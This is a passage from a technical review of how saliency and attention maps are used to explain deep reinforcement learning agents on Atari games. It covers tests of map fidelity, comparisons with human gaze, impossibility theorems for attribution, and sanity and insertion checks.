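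Mott and colleagues checked their maps in two ways. They computed blur maps for the same agent in Ms. Pac-Man, which corresponded well with the attention weights. The weights from one query matched the map for the policy, and those from another matched the map for the state value. They also set every weight below a tenth of the highest to zero, rescaled the rest and let the agent play 15 times. Its score was 88 ± 11 per cent of the original in Breakout, 89 ± 13 in Ms. Pac-Man, 98 ± 12 in Space Invaders and 116 ± 29 in Seaquest. They concluded that performance does not degrade, although a loss of a fifth in the first two games would also fit these figures. The agent can evidently play without most of the low-weight areas, but the test doesn't show which of the high-weight areas it needs.

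### The dispute over attention in language models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained text classifiers with an attention layer over the words. They compared each word's weight with its gradient and with the change in output when they deleted the word. On a scale where 0 means no agreement in ranking and 1 means perfect agreement, weights and gradients mostly scored around 0.4 in networks that mix each word with its neighbours before the attention layer. In a simpler network without such mixing, they scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. Atari networks also mix neighbouring locations before the attention layer, so their weights may agree poorly with gradients too. Jain and Wallace also found that they could often substitute very different weights without changing the output. For one hostile film review, the original weights focused on "waste"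 and the substitute weights on "was", but the classifier gave the same verdict.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but rejected the argument from substitute weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so setting them separately for each text does not produce a rival model, and that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They proposed first testing whether a model needs attention at all. A classifier of news articles scored 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal weights on all words, so its learned weights could hardly explain much. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the drop was larger, from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the learned weights from the diabetes task to a simpler model that reads each word separately. It scored 0.753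 with these weights and 0.404 with equal ones, so the learned weights carry information about which words matter.

The two results are compatible, because attention weights can be informative on the whole and still rank the inputs wrongly for a particular decision. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for using saliency methods to find which inputs mattered, since they are designed for that purpose.

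An experiment could show whether a given agent's attention weights explain its choice of action. The experimenter would take many frames from ordinary play, set the weight of one location to zero, and recompute the action probabilities, once with the other weights rescaled and once without. If the weights explain the choice, removing a high-weight location should change the probabilities much more than removing a low-weight one. Mott and colleagues removed only low-weight locations. Training a second agent with equal weights everywhere would show whether the attention layer is needed for good play. Mott and colleagues tested something similar, an agent whose queries never change. It scored far lower than their main agent in five of seven games, about the same in Enduro and much higher in Seaquest. Even a clear result would apply only to locations on the grid. To support a claim about an object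 such as the ball, the experimenter would still have to alter that object in the frame.

Recent work on agents has not settled on one view of attention. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists insight into the agent's focus as a benefit of attention, and *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) presents an attention-based module that needs little change to the network and no memory layer. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent with four transformer layers, which are built around attention, but draws its maps with a gradient method and relevance propagation instead of the attention weights.

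### Comparing maps with human gaze

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with where people look. Most such comparisons for Atari use *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), which recorded four amateurs playing 20 games for 117 hours. The eye tracker's average error was less than 1 per cent of the screen. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, because at the normal 60 frames per second, human reaction time would pair each action with a frame from about a quarter of a second too late. The pauses also gave players time to look around. One player spent 1.16 seconds and several eye movements on a crowded frame in Frostbite, so the data show how people look when they have time to plan.

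Nikulin and colleagues compared their attention maps with these recordings. They rescaled each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged its values at the points where people had looked. The result expected by chance is 0.

| Game | Score, Sparse | Score, Dense | Gaze match, Sparse | Gaze match, Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 624 | 532 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| Enduro | 5,094 | 2,114 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
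| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,421 | 4,977 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Seaquest | 2,440 | 1,368 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Space Invaders | 9,359 | 1,549 | 1.66 | −0.23 |

They write that all models beat chance, but the two negative averages contradict this. They compared five attention designs, and Sparse had the highest average score in each of these games. However, its maps were the closest to human gaze only in Enduro, and they were the furthest in Breakout.

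Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, found a closer link between gaze and skill, using blur maps of ordinary PPO agents. They trained five agents on each of six games and computed maps for 100 frames per game at successive stages of training. These frames had no recorded gaze because agents get into situations that good players avoid, so Guo and colleagues trained a network on Atari-HEAD to predict where a person would look. Its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.562 on recordings it had not seen.

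The correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after. During training, it closely tracked the game score (average correlation 0.813). Among agents trained with other methods, including DQN and A2C, those with higher scores tended to have more human-like maps (correlation 0.631, excluding Montezuma's Revenge, where most agents scored zero).

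More than half of the final agreement between the saliency maps and human gaze was present before the agents were trained. Part of the agreement may come from the blur method, which gives empty background a score of zero, because people rarely look at empty background either. The correlation with game score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. However, the maps' similarity to a map of simple visual features, such as colour and brightness, tended to fall as scores rose, so the maps were not becoming more similar to every reference.

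### What agreement with people is good for

Agreement with human gaze measures plausibility, or how sensible a map looks to people, but it cannot measure fidelity. If someone presented the gaze predictor's output as the saliency map of every agent, the map would agree perfectly with predicted human gaze, even for untrained agents, without using any information from the agents' networks. Conversely, a faithful map of a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle would highlight that paddle, and would score lower if people watched the ball.

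Guo and colleagues varied γ, the number that sets how much later rewards count, and found that the maps were most human-like at 0.9. At 0.9999, the map in Breakout was brightest on the number of remaining lives. That number matters only in the long run, and people seldom look at it because they can remember it. The lower agreement with human gaze may therefore reflect a real difference between the agents.

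Guo and colleagues also used gaze to diagnose mistakes, examining 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. They attributed the mistakes to perception in Montezuma's Revenge, where the maps were less human-like than usual, and to the choice of action in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where the maps were more human-like than usual. This diagnosis assumes the maps are faithful. If a map is dark on an approaching enemy, the agent may have ignored the enemy, or blurring the enemy may have failed to reveal its effect on the agent. Guo and colleagues recommend following up such hypotheses by changing the game state, and frames where map and gaze disagree are a sensible place to start.

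Gaze can also help in training, where the benefit can be measured by game score. Zhang and colleagues trained agents to imitate human players and more than doubled the agents' scores by adding a model of gaze. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) uses the same recordings to help train agents on Freeway, Seaquest and Asterix. But matching human gaze does not guarantee skill. *CR-Eyes* (2026) presents an Atari agent that moves a point of fixation across the screen as a person would, and in one case the agent found its own figure but still played badly. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Shuffling the gaze recordings between training examples cut the match with human gaze from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation, but accuracy fell only from 55.9 to 55.8 per cent.

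## Turning a highlighted region into a claim that can fail

Researchers usually go beyond describing where a saliency map is bright to explain why the agent acted as it did, and few check the explanation. Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers that cite gradient, blur, object or attention maps. The 46 claims in the survey came from the eleven papers that used maps as evidence about an agent.

| Kind of map | Claims | Offer an explanation | Come with a further experiment |
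|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Seventeen of the claims come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues, so the totals partly reflect how that group writes. Without that paper, 24 of the remaining 29 claims still offer an explanation.

Rupprecht and colleagues had concluded that their Seaquest agent did not understand the importance of surfacing for air. To test this, they simply let it play several games, and it mostly died of suffocation rather than collisions. Annasamy and Sycara tested the other two claims by altering the game and watching how the agent responded.

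### Two claims from the survey

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top, but they changed their minds when they saw the blur maps. While the ball approached, the agent seemed to attend to little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball", and after the shot the map was bright only around the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves, which works because Pong is predictable, and had overfitted to this opponent.

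"Not even the ball" could mean what Greydanus and colleagues measured, that blurring the ball in the newest frame barely changes the logits. It could also mean that the agent would make the same moves wherever the ball was. The map does not test that prediction about behaviour, because the agent may be using its memory of earlier frames to follow the ball. The ball's predictability also cannot explain why it is dark in one frame and bright in the other, since it moves just as predictably after the shot as before it. Greydanus and colleagues gave a separate reason for the second frame, which was that neither paddle could affect the outcome any more.

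The other claim comes from Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), who analysed DQN agents for three Atari games in *Graying the black box*. In Seaquest, the player shoots fish and rescues divers. Beside a gradient map, they wrote that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it "as an enemy" and was shooting at it. Their maps show which pixels most affect the network's value prediction. The diver's pixels could affect that prediction as strongly if the agent had learned that divers are worth collecting. The shooting is also weak evidence, because the agent might have been firing at a fish further along or firing all the time. Atrey and colleagues use this as their example of an irrefutable claim, since it is unclear what observation would count against a "misunderstanding".

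Zahavy and colleagues did better with another claim in the survey by suggesting a way to test it. In Breakout, the second screen differs from the first only in the score, and they suspected that their agent relied on the score display and might therefore play badly on the second screen. They suggested training an agent that cannot see those pixels. If that agent also played badly on the second screen, the case for their suspicion would be much weaker.

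### Subjectivity, unfalsifiability and cognitive bias

Atrey and colleagues name three faults in how people use saliency maps, one of which is subjectivity. No saliency method defines "aiming" or measures how much an agent does it, so the observer has to supply both the definition and the measure. In Enduro, for example, Yang and colleagues saw the bright area move from the other cars to the mileage board when 13 cars remained to be overtaken, and wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another observer might have said that the agent was checking how far it had to go.

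*Action Q-Transformer* (2023), published after the survey, still reads maps this way. It describes a Seaquest agent that attended to a fish at the upper left for the action "up and right" and to a fish at the lower left for "down and right", and concludes that the direction of movement coincides with the position of the fish. As described, the two match only vertically, unless the submarine was to the left of the fish.

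Claims about what an agent attends to can easily become unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would show them to be wrong. The oxygen bar in Seaquest is an example. Nikulin and colleagues saw it light up before their agent surfaced. *Action Q-Transformer* reports similar brightness and infers that its agent correctly recognises the need for oxygen. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), the bar was faintly visible on the value map of an agent that had never learned to surface. The paper interprets this as the agent realising the bar is important but not knowing what to do about it. If "the agent recognises the importance of oxygen" is true both of agents that surface and of agents that suffocate, it can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

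The same paper also contains a claim that could fail. One map was bright around one fish and nearly dark on two others. The paper concludes that the agent has memorized a routine of staying within a band of depths and shooting left and right, ignoring everything outside the band. It adds that the agent could hardly react if fish suddenly swam diagonally, from the top right to the bottom left. An experimenter could test this by making fish swim that way and counting how many the agent hits and how often it collides with one.

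Atrey and colleagues use "cognitive bias" to mean that people project their own understanding of a game onto the agent. People learn video games by sorting objects into classes and working out how these affect one another. They then assume that a bright region corresponds to a concept inside the agent, such as "ball", and that several bright regions together correspond to a strategy, such as building a tunnel. An agent may divide up the screen differently. In experiments by Greydanus and colleagues, some half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors they had emptied as a proxy for their own position, while the Pac-Man figure stayed dark. This is also an interpretation of a map, though most players would not have thought of it.

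A region can be bright even when it contains no information about the task. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical connection with the quantity to be predicted but help a model cancel noise in another variable. Suppose a game's ball and screen border flicker in step, and the network subtracts one from the other to get a clean signal. The network then depends on the border, even though the border contains no information about where the ball is. For linear models, gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation return the model's weights, so both would highlight the border. A reader might then invent a strategy for the agent that involves the border.

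### A template for testable claims

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

X is a set of things a person can name on the screen, R is something the network has learned to compute from the pixels, and B is a pattern of actions over many frames. In the paper's Breakout example, *bricks* (X) are salient, which implies that the agent has learned to *identify a partially complete tunnel* (R), resulting in *moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it* (B).

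The claim about the diver can be rewritten as follows.

1. Choose X. The concept is "divers", not the one diver in the printed frame. To establish that divers are salient, average the brightness in a box around each diver over many frames, and compare it with boxes of the same size in empty water.
2. Replace the mental verb with a representation R. "Misunderstands divers as enemies" becomes "responds to divers as it does to enemies".
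3. Derive a behaviour B. The agent should fire at a diver about as often as at an enemy in the same place, and more often than when nothing is there.
4. Describe the refuting observation. Take 200 situations from ordinary play and make three versions of each, with an enemy, a diver or empty water at the same spot. Let the agent play on for one second and count how often it fires towards the spot.

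The rewritten claim reads: {divers} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {to respond to divers as to enemies} resulting in {firing at divers about as often as at enemies, and more often than at empty water}. These are some possible results, with invented numbers:

| Fires at enemy | Fires at diver | Fires at empty water | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 20% | The claim survives |
| 80% | 25% | 20% | Refuted: the agent treats divers differently from enemies |
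| 80% | 78% | 77% | Refuted: the agent fires whatever is there |

Even the result in the top row would not establish R, because the agent might fire at anything that moves at its own depth. A fourth version, with a moving shape that never appears in training, could separate these explanations. A refutation would show that the chain as a whole is wrong but not which link is at fault, because the network might represent divers and enemies in the same way early on and still distinguish them in a later layer. The arrow in the template therefore marks an inference that has to be defended, not a logical implication.

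The template only covers bright regions, so the Pong claim has to start from what was bright: {the agent's own paddle} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a fixed series of moves} resulting in {the same moves when the ball takes a different course}. An experimenter could test this by changing the ball's height when it is halfway across the screen. If the paddle follows the ball to its new height, the claim is false, no matter how dark the ball was on the map.

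### Where a saliency method intervenes

Such tests change something different from what a saliency method changes. Atrey and colleagues show the difference with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to determine the second. In simplified form, it is the chain

game state → pixels → logits → action

The action in turn affects the next game state, so the chain repeats at every step.

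A saliency method intervenes on the pixels. When it blurs the ball in Pong, the image depends on the experimenter's edit as well as the game state, and the ball does not move in the emulator's memory. The method then compares the agent's logits before and after the blur, without measuring its behaviour. An experimenter can intervene one step earlier by changing the ball's position in memory. The game then draws the frame itself, so the ball, the paddles and the score all belong to one possible game state. The game can also run on from that state, with the ball bouncing off whatever it hits, so the experimenter can observe what the agent does.

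Editing the picture can sometimes be an adequate substitute for changing the game state. Atrey and colleagues point out that an experimenter without access to the game state could move the bricks in Breakout by repainting the pixels. If the repainted frame is identical to one the game would have drawn, the network's response to that frame must be the same. The two methods differ over time, as when the Seaquest agent of Mott and colleagues kept firing at a fish that existed only in the picture.

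Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Atari example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | same | same | Blurring the ball in Pong |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | same | Moving the whole brick wall in Breakout sideways, tunnel included |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | Moving the player's figure in Amidar to another part of the grid |

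A semantics-preserving intervention suits a claim about a general concept, because an agent that has learned to recognise tunnels should recognise a tunnel anywhere. In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that changes more than the one thing it was meant to change. For example, moving the Amidar figure to see how the agent reacts to one enemy also changes the figure's distances to all the other enemies and the paths within reach, so any change in the agent's behaviour could have several causes.

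The same edit can preserve the concept in one claim and alter the concept in another. Moving the brick wall sideways preserves "a tunnel through the bricks" but alters "a tunnel above the paddle". To preserve the second concept, the edit has to move the paddle and ball with the wall.

The most direct test of whether an agent relies on a concept is to deliberately change that concept and nothing else, but the classification has no obvious place for this test. Replacing a diver with an enemy changes the pixels, the game state and the concept, so it would count as a fat-hand intervention under the table. But Atrey and colleagues define a fat-hand intervention as one that unintentionally alters other relevant things, which a clean swap does not do. An experimenter should therefore list what else an edit changes before relying on the label.

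### What no formula can guarantee

Such experiments will still be needed even with a better saliency formula, at least within one large family of methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the current input and its average output over a set of reference inputs. It is linear, in their sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's part of the output whenever the output is a sum of one part per feature.

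Shapley values have both properties, as does SHAP, the best-known software for estimating them. The integrated gradients method also has both. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the actual image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. The theorem applies to any class of models that can represent piecewise linear functions, including networks built from the units a DQN uses.

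Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading the scores as a statistical test. The user wants to know whether the output stays constant or varies when one feature changes within some distance of its present value. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "varies" when it does vary, and specificity is the probability of answering "constant" when it is constant. A perfect test has 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and says "varies" 30 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for interpreting its scores, the theorem gives

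specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

as a guarantee over the whole class of models. Without further assumptions about the network, the user cannot conclude that the scores are any better than guessing.

For example, suppose that an agent's output depends only on the ball's height, which ranges from 0 to 1, and that all heights are equally common among the reference inputs. The ball is now at 0.5, where the output is 1. Because height is the only feature, completeness fixes its score at 1 minus the average output over the reference inputs.

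- Agent A's output is 1 for heights between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.2 and the score 0.8.
- Agent B's output climbs steadily from 0 to 2 between heights 0.4 and 0.6 and is 0 elsewhere. The average is again 0.2 and the score 0.8.
- Agent C's output is 1 at every height. The average is 1 and the score 0.

A real network would join the pieces with steep ramps, which changes the averages slightly. A and B get the same score, although only B responds when the ball moves a little. A and C behave identically near the ball's present height, but one scores 0.8 and the other 0. The score depends on what the network does when the ball is far from its present height, but the user wanted to know what it does when the ball is near it.

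The theorem shows that for every network on which a reading rule succeeds, there is an equally simple one on which it fails. It does not show that every Shapley map of a trained agent is misleading, because training might favor networks on which the rule succeeds. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on real data, including wine-quality ratings and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Tests based on SHAP and integrated gradients still performed close to guessing. The experiments did not include game-playing agents.

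Most of the maps in the survey fall outside the theorem because they are not complete. Gradients, blur scores, SARFA scores, attention weights, and the drop in a Q-value when an object disappears do not in general add up to the required difference. A plain gradient is also correct by definition if it is read only as describing the effect of very small changes.

Falling outside this theorem does not show that a method is reliable. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a negative result for gradients with a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model might be computing, measured by how well functions in that set can fit random labels. If we know only that a function is differentiable and bounded, its gradient at one point is not informative,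 because we can bend the function in a tiny area around that point to give it any slope there without changing its values at the other data points.

Gradients become informative if the function is known to have small slopes and little curvature, or if the explanation is known to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Günther and colleagues proved this for tabular data and left images to future work. Still, someone with an Atari saliency map could sensibly recompute it for several nearly identical frames before basing a claim on it.

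According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once ("complete" has a different meaning in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues). The proof assumes little more than that some equally good models use the features differently. In Pong, for example, one agent might follow the ball and another the opponent's paddle, and both might win. A ranking that is right for one would then be wrong for the other. Researchers who make a claim about "the Pong agent" should therefore specify which trained network they mean, or test several.

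Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a positive result, for a method that needs no attribution scores. The user tries n different values of the feature, runs the model on each and checks whether the output changes. Suppose that the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, that the values lie within a distance δ of the present one, and that the user is looking for variation of size ε. Then there is a test with a specificity of 1 and

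sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 10, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, ten runs give a sensitivity of 0.89 and twenty runs give 0.99. An experimenter could apply the same idea to the ball's height in Pong by having the game draw the ball at twenty heights and recording the logits for each. The guarantee holds only if the limit L does, and L may not hold for a network that takes in pixels, because the network's output may change abruptly when the ball moves by one row.

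## Checking that a map reflects the network

When an experiment refutes a claim about an agent, the saliency map may have been wrong, or somebody may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct map. Huber and colleagues point out that the experiment alone does not show which, so it helps to check the map's fidelity separately. Two checks do this without human interpretation. In a sanity check, the experimenter replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, which should change the map. In an insertion test, the experimenter hides the whole frame and reveals it a few pixels at a time, starting with those the map scores highest, and the network's output should recover quickly.

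### Randomising the weights

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It contains no trained network, but in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output for photographs looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They concluded that people cannot judge a saliency method by eye and instead proposed a test, which can be applied to an Atari agent.

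1. Compute the saliency maps of the trained network for a set of frames.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, leave the other layers alone, and compute the maps again for the same frames.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue towards the input until no learned weights remain. A DQN has five layers with weights, so this gives five new maps per frame.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

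The first randomisation, of the output layer, is the most informative. This layer turns the last hidden layer's activations into Q-values, so changing its weights changes which action has the highest Q-value. A map that stays the same after this change can't explain why the agent chooses one action over another.

There are several ways to measure how similar two saliency maps are. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from least to most important. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and dark, and a third measure compares the directions of the edges.

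Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on networks that classify photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the grids of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random.

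Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. For one photograph of a bird, the map still showed a recognisable bird after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone looking at the map would have missed the change of signs because the bird was still visible.

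The bird remains visible because the map is a product of two factors, one of which is the image. The effect is strongest for images with an empty background, and many Atari games have a black one. If black is coded as 0, the product is 0 at every background pixel, so the ball and the paddles stand out on the map of any network, trained or not.

Plain gradients can also trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one convolutional layer whose outputs are summed. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same pattern of units is active throughout an area of uniform colour, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near edges. They suspect that something similar happens in deeper networks.

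"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first compares a trained network's maps with those produced after its weights are randomized. The second compares the maps of networks trained on the correct labels with those of networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Atari agents learn from rewards and have no labels to shuffle, so work on agents has used the test with random weights.

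A worthless method can easily pass the sanity check. For example, a program could colour every pixel at random, using the network's weights as the random seed. Its maps would change completely whenever a weight changed, but they would explain nothing. The check can therefore rule a method out, but passing it is only weak evidence that the brightest pixels are the ones the network relies on.

### Why the blur map hardly depended on the output layer

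Huber and colleagues ran what they believe are the first sanity checks of perturbation maps for any kind of network. They trained DQN agents on Breakout and Space Invaders, which DQNs play very well, and on Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, which DQNs play badly. Huber and colleagues computed maps for 1,000 frames of each game with five methods: occlusion sensitivity, the blur map of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME.

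They adjusted the similarity measures on pairs of random maps until the average similarity was below 0.04, so that a high value would indicate that two maps were alike. Randomising a layer sometimes only turns a map into its negative, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

Most of the methods clearly depended on the learned weights. LIME scored high on the measure of edge directions, but probably for a harmless reason. It divides a frame into the same segments regardless of the network, so the borders between segments stay in place while the scores inside them change.

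The blur map was the exception, since it changed little when the output layer was randomized. Huber and colleagues looked for the cause by altering one part of the method at a time. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. Changing the formula to score only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, made the map depend far more on the output layer. They think the original formula measures general disturbance of the outputs rather than a change specific to one action.

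A short calculation supports this. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the 512 units of the last hidden layer, and wₐ the output weights for action a. The blur score is then

S = ½ Σₐ (wₐ · Δh)²

If the weights are random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are n actions, the average of this score is

½ nσ² |Δh|²

which contains no trace of any particular output weights. A blur that disturbs the hidden layer strongly gets a high score under almost any output layer. For a single action, wₐ · Δh can be positive or negative, and new weights can reverse it at one location and leave it alone at another.

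Many published claims about Atari agents rely on blur maps, and this result weakens those that explain why an agent chose an action. It has less effect on claims that the network processes an object, because a large change in the hidden layer when the object is blurred is evidence that it does.

### Relevance maps that lose the decision

Some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation have a similar weakness for a different reason. The basic rule given earlier counts negative contributions as well as positive ones, but a popular variant, known as the z⁺ or α1β0 rule, uses only the positive ones:

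Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺] Rⱼ

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, analysed what happens when a program applies this rule layer after layer. Each step backwards multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. Normalising the map for display then removes the multiple.

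A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30 per cent to the second. The second unit passes 40 per cent to the first unit below and 60 per cent to the second. The map for moving left starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the map for moving right starts with all of it on the second.

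| Layers passed | Moving left | Moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| 1 | 70 / 30 | 40 / 60 |
| 2 | 61 / 39 | 52 / 48 |
| 3 | 58 / 42 | 56 / 44 |

After three layers, the explanations for two opposite actions are nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues found the same effect in VGG-16, a deep image classifier, where the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for a photograph of a cat and a dog. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also reports that relevance maps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of VGG-16 were randomised.

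Of the modified backpropagation methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because it handles positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other at every layer. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. The basic relevance rule also avoids convergence because its matrices contain negative entries. However, in a typical network without constant terms, it gives the gradient multiplied by the input, which highlights every figure on a black screen.

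A later paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), argues that these maps represent the input information used in a decision and should not be read as scores for the inputs. It also mentions that such methods have detected spurious correlations. On that view, a relevance map could help show which objects a network detects, even if it cannot show why the agent chose a particular action.

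This matters for recent work on Atari because *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the α1β0 rule in every layer but the first for its main Atari results. The problem is probably milder there than in VGG-16, since convergence needs depth and an Atari network has only five layers with weights. The maps also clearly depend on training. On a scale where 0 means agents trained with different algorithms have indistinguishable attention profiles and 1 means complete separation, the four games scored between 0.80 and 0.93. But differences in the early layers alone could produce this separation, so the maps may still depend only weakly on the output layer. Randomising only that layer and recomputing the profiles would test this directly.

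### The dispute over the sanity check

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images as well as the saliency method. For example, a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A correct map of a trained classifier highlights the digit, and a correct map of a random network might too, because random filters respond to it. The two maps would then look alike even though nothing is wrong with the saliency method.

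To separate the two explanations, they designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the picture. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, both to 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for random networks.

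This objection is fairly strong for Atari. A Pong frame contains two paddles, a ball and the score, so there are few places where the maps of a trained and an untrained network could differ. Similar maps on such frames would be weak evidence against a saliency method.

Yona and Greenfeld's objection does not explain the blur map's poor result, though. Huber and colleagues compared two formulas on the same agents and frames, and the map changed much more under one than under the other, so the choice of images cannot explain the difference. The objection also does not refute the result of Sixt and colleagues, because Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with networks whose weights were all random or came from another task. Maps can differ in that comparison even if they hardly depend on the last layers.

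Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a saliency method should depend on the network. They mainly conclude that the check is too weak to choose between methods, since both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass it on suitable tasks. Hedström and colleagues revisited the subject in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). *Attention Trajectories* cites both papers when it notes that an agent's attention profile depends somewhat on the saliency method.

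### Revealing pixels in order of importance

The insertion test goes further than the sanity check by checking whether the highest-scoring pixels matter most to the output. Huber and colleagues applied it to each frame.

1. Replace every pixel with a fill, either black or random noise.
2. Reveal the 84 positions that the map ranks highest, about 1.2 per cent of the frame.
3. Run the network and record its output for the action that the map explains.
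4. Reveal the next 84 positions, and repeat until the whole frame is visible.
5. Plot the output against the number of steps and take the area under the curve, which amounts to its average height.

If four steps bring an output to 70, 90, 100 and 100 per cent of its original value, the score is 0.9. A worse map might bring it to 10, 20, 30 and 100 per cent and score 0.4. A map of random numbers provides a baseline that any useful method should beat.

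Another test, deletion, starts with the full frame and hides the most important pixels first. Huber and colleagues left it out because it is too similar to how perturbation maps are made.

A DQN's output reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is, so they measured two quantities. To represent state value, they used the action's Q-value, divided by its value on the original frame so that every curve ends at 1. They also estimated the action's advantage by subtracting the average Q-value over all actions. With two fills, this gives four scores per method and game.

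Each method was tuned with the same test on ten varied frames, but a limit of three seconds per map ruled out some better-scoring settings. For occlusion, single-pixel patches had the best combined score, 6.76, but took 10.9 seconds per map. Patches of 2 × 2 pixels took 2.8 seconds and scored 2.33. The benchmark therefore compares reasonably fast versions of the methods rather than the best possible ones.

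The table shows the best method in each case, with the random map for comparison. It counts the three versions of LIME, which divide the frame differently, as one method.

| Game and fill | Q-value: best method | Q-value: random map | Advantage: best method | Advantage: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, black | Occlusion, 3.08 | 0.53 | SARFA, 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, black | LIME, 7.48 | 2.13 | LIME, 0.71 | 0.07 |
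| Frostbite, black | Occlusion, 5.65 | 0.51 | SARFA, 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, black | LIME, 1.11 | 0.56 | SARFA, 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, noise | RISE, 1.10 | 0.85 | RISE, −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, noise | LIME, −0.48 | −2.21 | RISE, 0.85 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite, noise | RISE, 0.92 | 0.88 | Blur map, 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, noise | RISE, −0.39 | −1.10 | LIME, 0.87 | 0.89 |

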